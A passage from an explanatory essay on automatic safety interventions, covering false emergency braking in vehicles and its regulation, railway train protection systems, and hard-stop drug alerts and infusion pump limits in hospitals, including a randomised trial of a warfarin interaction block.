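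Automatic braking also activates falsely in heavy trucks, and a truck that stops in a traffic lane is a serious hazard. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. In comments on a proposed rule for heavy vehicles, truckers blamed false activations on bridge shadows and on guardrails along curves, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade press article.

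Complaints cannot establish the rate of false braking, because most drivers who experience it never write to a regulator, and some who do may have missed a real hazard. The Tesla figures amount to one complaint per 1,200 cars, but the true number of events could be many times higher.

Cars can tolerate far more false activations than aircraft flight control systems can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver hits the car in front once in 100 years of driving and that emergency braking halves this rate. If one false activation in 500 causes a collision, the system prevents more crashes than it causes as long as it brakes falsely fewer than 2.5 times a year. Most false activations do little harm because the car slows only for a moment and the driver behind has time to react.

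A faulty software update can introduce the same defect into thousands of cars at once. In October 2021 Tesla recalled more than 11,000 cars because an update to its driver-assistance software could cause false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. Tesla corrected the fault with another update, but a similar fault in a system that drivers could not cancel would be much more dangerous.

### What the law requires, and who can switch it off

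*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a current US federal regulation (eCFR), will soon require automatic emergency braking on every new light vehicle. The system must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

In track tests, the car must not touch the target. Testers drive the car at a stationary dummy car at up to 80 km/h without pressing the brake pedal. In tests at up to 100 km/h, they press the pedal one second after the warning, so the system has to add to the driver's braking. In both cases they release the accelerator soon after the warning, so the tests do not show what happens if a driver keeps pressing it.

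The standard also limits false braking. In two test situations, one of which involves driving over a steel plate like those used in roadworks, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. These tests do not cover all the shadows, bridges and bends that a car will meet, so a car could pass them and still brake falsely in traffic.

Manufacturers must not fit a switch just for turning automatic braking off. They can allow it to be disabled in police vehicles, when the driver selects a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or when another function would interfere with it. The system must normally come back on each time the driver starts the car.

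NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) rejected carmakers' requests for an off switch and for cars to be allowed to hit the test target at up to 10 km/h. The industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that only one 2023 model had avoided the target at every test speed, and that it had still failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the car had not been designed to meet the standard and cost less than the average new vehicle. It also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h, in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target every time rose from 10 per cent for 2023 models to 56 per cent for 2024 models.

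The Alliance challenged the rule in court, calling the requirement to avoid contact at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) unrealistic. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year and prevent at least 24,000 injuries, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Two years later NHTSA partly accepted the industry's view. On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking and its dangers.

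*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, that calls the delay unnecessary. The group has a point about pedestrians, who gain least from present systems and would benefit most from better performance at night. But the braking calculation above suggests that carmakers find the high-speed tests so hard because, to avoid all contact, a car has to start braking while its driver could still steer clear.

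Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required all new cars to have automatic emergency braking that responds to vehicles ahead since July 2024, and to pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. Drivers must be able to override the braking. They may also switch the system off, but only through a sequence of actions, and it comes back on the next time they start the car.

The American rule for stability control, which has covered all new light vehicles since September 2011, similarly permits an off switch as long as the system turns back on at the next start. A driver stuck in deep snow has a good reason to use it, because some wheelspin can help the car move. Few drivers have as good a reason to disable emergency braking for a whole journey, but a switch that resets lets a driver whose car has a faulty sensor stop repeated false braking on the way to a garage.

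### How railways enforce signals and speed

A train driver cannot steer around an obstacle and may need more than a kilometre to stop. Railways therefore control trains with signals and speed limits, and a protection system only has to check whether the driver is obeying them.

Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) uses pairs of radio loops between the rails. On the approach to a red signal, the first loop starts a timer on the train. If the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes come on. With a timer of one second and loops 18 metres apart, for example, the system would stop any train travelling faster than 18 metres per second, or about 40 mph. Another pair of loops at the signal stops any train that passes it at red.

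The system holds the brakes on for about a minute, so the driver cannot cancel the braking immediately. The limit is soft because a driver who has the signaller's permission to pass a red signal can press a button beforehand that briefly suspends the automatic stop.

TPWS is cheap, but it checks speed only where there are loops, and the original version could not always stop the fastest trains in time. British railways chose it over full automatic protection, which monitors a train continuously, because they could install it much sooner. They finished fitting it to the main network at the end of 2003. By the end of that decade, the industry used a risk model to estimate that the risk from trains passing red signals was about a tenth of its 2001 level. Better driver training and newer trains also contributed to this reduction.

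Positive train control, the American system, is more thorough. An onboard computer holds a map of the track with its speed limits and receives the state of signals and switches by radio. It continually calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in the distance d that remains:

v = √(2ad)

If a train's brakes can slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second, the highest speed from which it can stop before a red signal is 114 km/h at a kilometre away and 57 km/h at 250 metres. A computer warns a driver who approaches this limit and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond.

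Congress ordered railways to install positive train control, which brakes trains automatically, in 2008, after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Railways were still installing the system in May 2015, when an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people. The system would have slowed the train, but it was not yet working on that stretch. It has covered all the required lines, about 57,500 miles, since the end of 2020.

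At Philadelphia, a computer could have detected the driver's error from the train's position and speed alone, because no driver has a good reason to enter a 50 mph curve at 106 mph. A car's computer, by contrast, has to infer from camera images whether a shape is a pedestrian or a shadow, and often lacks a reliable record even of the speed limit. European law has required new cars to have speed assistance since July 2024, but the driver can override it, partly because cameras misread signs and maps go out of date.

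A false activation on a railway also does little harm, because the signalling keeps other trains away from the stopped train and the passengers just arrive late. In the threshold formula, H may be hundreds of deaths while F is usually a delay, so the machine should stop the train even if the driver is very unlikely to be wrong. Exceptions include a train on fire in a tunnel, which may need to reach the open air, and a long freight train, which hard braking can derail.

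Crews can still disable protection they find inconvenient. On 7 March 2015, a steam-hauled excursion train passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett in England and stopped across a junction that an express had cleared less than a minute earlier. British investigators found that the crew had isolated TPWS to avoid an automatic stop after the driver failed to acknowledge an earlier warning. They only wanted to avoid a delay, whereas the crew of the Trident at Staines had disabled their protection because they could not understand what it was doing.

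## Computer blocks on dangerous prescriptions

Blocking a prescription can leave a patient without a drug they need, whereas stopping a train usually only delays its passengers. In many hospitals, doctors order drugs through a computer that checks each order against the patient's allergies, test results and other drugs. Questionable orders are so common that researchers can test blocks in randomised trials, which would be impossible with a stick pusher.

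### Reminders, warnings and blocks

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, a review by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), distinguishes three kinds of alert. A passive alert gives information and requires no response. A soft stop lets the doctor continue after entering a reason. A hard stop prevents the order altogether or allows it only if a third party, such as a pharmacist, approves it.

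An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses three similar levels. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, counted how many of the prescriptions flagged in 2024 were never issued:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
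| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

More forceful alerts stopped more prescriptions, but the three alert levels covered different errors, so force may not explain the whole difference. Across all levels, the system stopped 68 per cent of prescriptions with a questionable dose or frequency, but fewer than 2 per cent of those for a questionable use of the drug. Doctors may be more willing to correct a wrong number than to reconsider a diagnosis.

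A stopped prescription was not necessarily a mistake either. When a doctor gave a reason for ignoring a warning and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to object. Pharmacists approved 868 of the 1,089 prescriptions they ruled on, or 80 per cent. Thirty seconds is short for a careful review, but the approval rate suggests that many of these doctors had good reasons.

The number of flagged prescriptions also depends on how the hospital writes its rules. In April 2024 its pharmacists revised the dose rule for a children's nasal spray. The system had been flagging two to four prescriptions for the spray each month, and in May it flagged 3,022.

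### Why doctors dismiss most alerts

At a large hospital in Alabama, doctors and other prescribers dismissed 98.9 per cent of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that fewer than one alert in ten concerned the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record. The others concerned related drugs.

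In 70 per cent of cases, the patient had already received the drug at the hospital. Some of those patients may have developed the allergy from that earlier dose. But in 52 per cent of all cases, staff had given the drug after someone recorded the allergy, which is better evidence that the patient could tolerate it.

Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expected an alert to be false and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss it. The dismissal rates suggest the same habit, since doctors dismissed 98.5 per cent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 per cent of the rest. The rate was also almost the same whether or not the patient had taken the drug before.

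The threshold formula misses this problem because it assesses each alert separately. If a serious allergic reaction does 1,000 times as much harm as an interruption (an invented ratio), an alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of a reaction exceeds 0.1 per cent. Nearly every alert might pass that test, but each false alert makes doctors less likely to read the next one, so a set of individually reasonable alerts can be useless as a whole.

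Doctors pay more attention to some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 per cent. They accepted 40 per cent of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 96 per cent for those who had not. Unlike the doctors in Alabama, they seem to have considered the patient's history before responding.

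Doctors can also have a good reason to dismiss an alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, doctors dismissed more than half of them, often because they wanted to repeat the measurement or talk to the patient first. Some alerts are wrong. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all marked as high severity, and judged the content of 17 per cent inappropriate.

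### The trial of a nearly hard stop

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger intervention in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

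*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the block worked. If a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once, a window displayed a message that the computer could not process the order and that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The clinician could get past the block by telephoning the pharmacy, or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians gave that reason only seven times.

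The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them doctors in training, to the block or to normal practice. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned clinicians to warn them about the combination, while the computer recorded when the block would have appeared. The main outcome was whether the clinician reordered the drug within ten minutes.

| | Block | Pharmacist's call |
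|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who triggered the alert, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

Clinicians reordered the drug after 43 per cent of alerts with the block and 86 per cent without it, so the block cut reordering by half. Strom and Schinnar describe the clinicians who faced the block as 88 per cent less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The block worked best in the first three months and then steadily less well, although the two groups still differed at the end.

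The measure may have favoured the block, because a pharmacist could easily take more than ten minutes to call. If the doctor changed the prescription after that, it would not have counted as a success for the control group.

The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it thought the block was certain to work and the control group would go without it. The board agreed on condition that the researchers check for harm every month. They found four patients whose treatment had suffered:

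- One waited three days for the antibiotic.
- One, who was critically ill, did not receive the antibiotic to prevent infection.
- One waited one day for warfarin.
- One waited three days for warfarin.

The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, after six months instead of the planned seven. The hospitals kept using pharmacists' calls. Penn Medicine reported in 2010 that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons, as with some HIV patients.

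### How an effective block can delay treatment

The trial's main outcome measured whether clinicians abandoned a blocked prescription, regardless of whether they were right to. A doctor who abandoned an unnecessary antibiotic and one who left a patient without essential warfarin for three days both counted as successes.

In an invented example, the computer blocks orders for 100 patients. Eighty could safely take something else, and 20 need both drugs despite the risk of bleeding. If doctors give up on 57 per cent of the orders in each group, the block spares about 46 patients an unnecessary risk and deprives about 11 of a drug they need. It does more good than harm only if depriving a patient of a needed drug is less than about four times as harmful as giving both drugs unnecessarily.

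Suppose instead that doctors call the pharmacy to get the order through for nine in ten of the patients who need both drugs, and abandon it for the rest. The block then deprives two patients of treatment instead of 11, and is worthwhile unless a missed treatment does about 23 times as much harm. The block's value therefore depends heavily on whether doctors with a good reason can get past it, and the percentage of abandoned orders does not measure this.

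The wording of the alert probably made this harder. It made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but not for those who urgently needed warfarin. A doctor ordering warfarin was told to stop the antibiotic, which didn't help if the patient needed both. Yet most doctors were trying to order warfarin. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that it accounted for 78 of the 83 orders that clinicians in the block group placed again.

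A telephone call is also easy to postpone on a busy ward. If the doctor goes off duty before calling, the next doctor may see no sign that a drug is missing. A pilot can at least notice when an anti-stall system lowers the nose by mistake.

Unlike the computer, a pharmacist who calls the doctor after the order can ask why the patient needs both drugs. The calls stopped far fewer orders than the computer block did, but they did not delay treatment while the doctor looked for someone to approve the order.

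### Better prescribing and healthier patients

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops, and most reported that the blocks changed clinicians' behaviour as intended. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of 15 studies found that care delivery improved, with fewer unnecessary scans, for example, but only half of those that measured patients' health found a benefit. The benefits included fewer blood clots in injured patients and fewer allergic reactions to drugs.

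Four studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and three favoured hard stops. None compared how often the two kinds harmed patients, so the review cannot show whether hard stops are worth the risk.

The review also found that staff worked around the blocks. In one study, clinicians at a hospital avoided a form for chemotherapy notes because they could not continue without stating the purpose of the treatment. In another, researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the level that triggered a block. In a third, clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even if this made the record inaccurate. A false entry can do more harm than a dismissed alert, because other staff may later rely on it.

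A newer review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), found the same gap between prescribing and health across 69 studies of alerts of all kinds. Fifty-eight studies reported better prescribing. Only about one in seven measured what happened to patients, and seven of the studies that did found a benefit.

Recent randomised trials have mostly tested advice rather than blocks. In the INSPIRE trials, American hospitals showed doctors a prompt when they ordered a powerful antibiotic for a patient with a low risk of resistant infection, defined as below 10 per cent in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Extended-Spectrum Antibiotic Prescription Reduced With Help of Stewardship Prompt*. In a trial of urinary infections at 59 hospitals, the prompts reduced use of these antibiotics by 17 per cent without lengthening stays or sending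 more patients to intensive care. Two further trials, published in 2025, found that prompts also safely reduced use of these antibiotics for skin and abdominal infections, according to CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections*.

A 2026 trial tested reminders to family doctors about drugs that are risky for older people, leaving the doctors free to disagree. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Study Finds Simple EHR Alerts Help Doctors Safely Reduce Risky Medications* reports that the reminders helped doctors stop or reduce the drugs. This weakens the assumption that only a block can overcome alert fatigue, though reminders are not a substitute for a block on a combination that could kill within days. There seems to have been no new randomised trial of a true block in 2025 or 2026.

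Alerts can also fail unnoticed for some time. During a trial of messages to prescribers about blood-thinning drugs, a programming error disrupted delivery for the last seven months, according to *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing*. A doctor who relied on such messages might assume that a prescription was safe because no message came.

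### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse enters. Many pumps store a list of drugs with soft and hard dose limits. The nurse can confirm a dose above the soft limit after a warning, but must lower a dose above the hard limit.

Suppose a doctor prescribes 8 units an hour of a drug for which the pump has a soft limit of 15 and a hard limit of 30 (all invented figures). If a nurse types 80, the pump will block the dose. If the nurse types 18, the pump will show a warning, but the nurse may dismiss it if most such warnings are false. If the nurse types 12, there will be no warning, although the dose is 50 per cent too high. Unless the hospital has linked the pump to its ordering system, the pump can check only whether a dose is plausible for the drug, not whether it matches the prescription.

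Hard limits work best against gross errors, such as a tenfold overdose, because almost no patient could need the dose entered. Soft limits can catch smaller errors, but they also interrupt nurses treating patients who need unusual doses. A patient in shock may need an exceptional dose within minutes, so even a short block can be dangerous.

Nurses can often avoid both kinds of limit by running the pump in a basic mode, in which they enter a flow rate without naming the drug. They can also select a different drug with wider limits, or enter a false body weight. A hard limit that is too strict may drive staff to use these workarounds, and the patient then loses the protection of the soft limit as well.

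### What randomisation adds to accident reports

Investigators of a plane crash have to estimate what would have happened without the override, but the Philadelphia trial had a control group for comparison. Clinicians in that group dropped 13.5 per cent of the orders without a block. Those in the other group, who faced the block, dropped 57 per cent, so the block accounted for roughly 44 percentage points.

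Accident reports would also have misrepresented the harm. A patient who bleeds after taking both drugs may prompt an investigation, but one who waits a day for warfarin and doesn't develop a clot probably won't. The researchers found the delays because they checked for them every month.

Random assignment also guards against overly optimistic results. In the review by Bell and colleagues, 50 of 56 non-randomised studies reported better prescribing, compared with 8 of 13 randomised trials. Most of the non-randomised studies compared prescribing before and after introducing an alert, and 40 did not adjust for seasonal changes. The trials may have tested harder problems, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons.

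The Philadelphia trial was randomised, but it did not settle whether the block did more good than harm. The researchers counted only delays that they linked to the block, so there is no equivalent figure for the control group. They did not establish how many patients bled, and the trial was too small to show whether the block reduced bleeding anyway. If, hypothetically, a block cut serious bleeding from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, a trial would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This trial had 52 patients in one group and 44 in the other, and at that rate of enrolment it would have taken more than nine years to reach the required size.

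The trial also tested only one pair of drugs, chosen because their danger together was unusually well established. For a weaker interaction, H in the threshold formula would be smaller, but a delay could do just as much harm. A hospital that blocked hundreds of combinations would interrupt its doctors far more often. The effect of a single block faded within months, and doctors who saw blocks every day might learn to bypass them as automatically as they now dismiss alerts.
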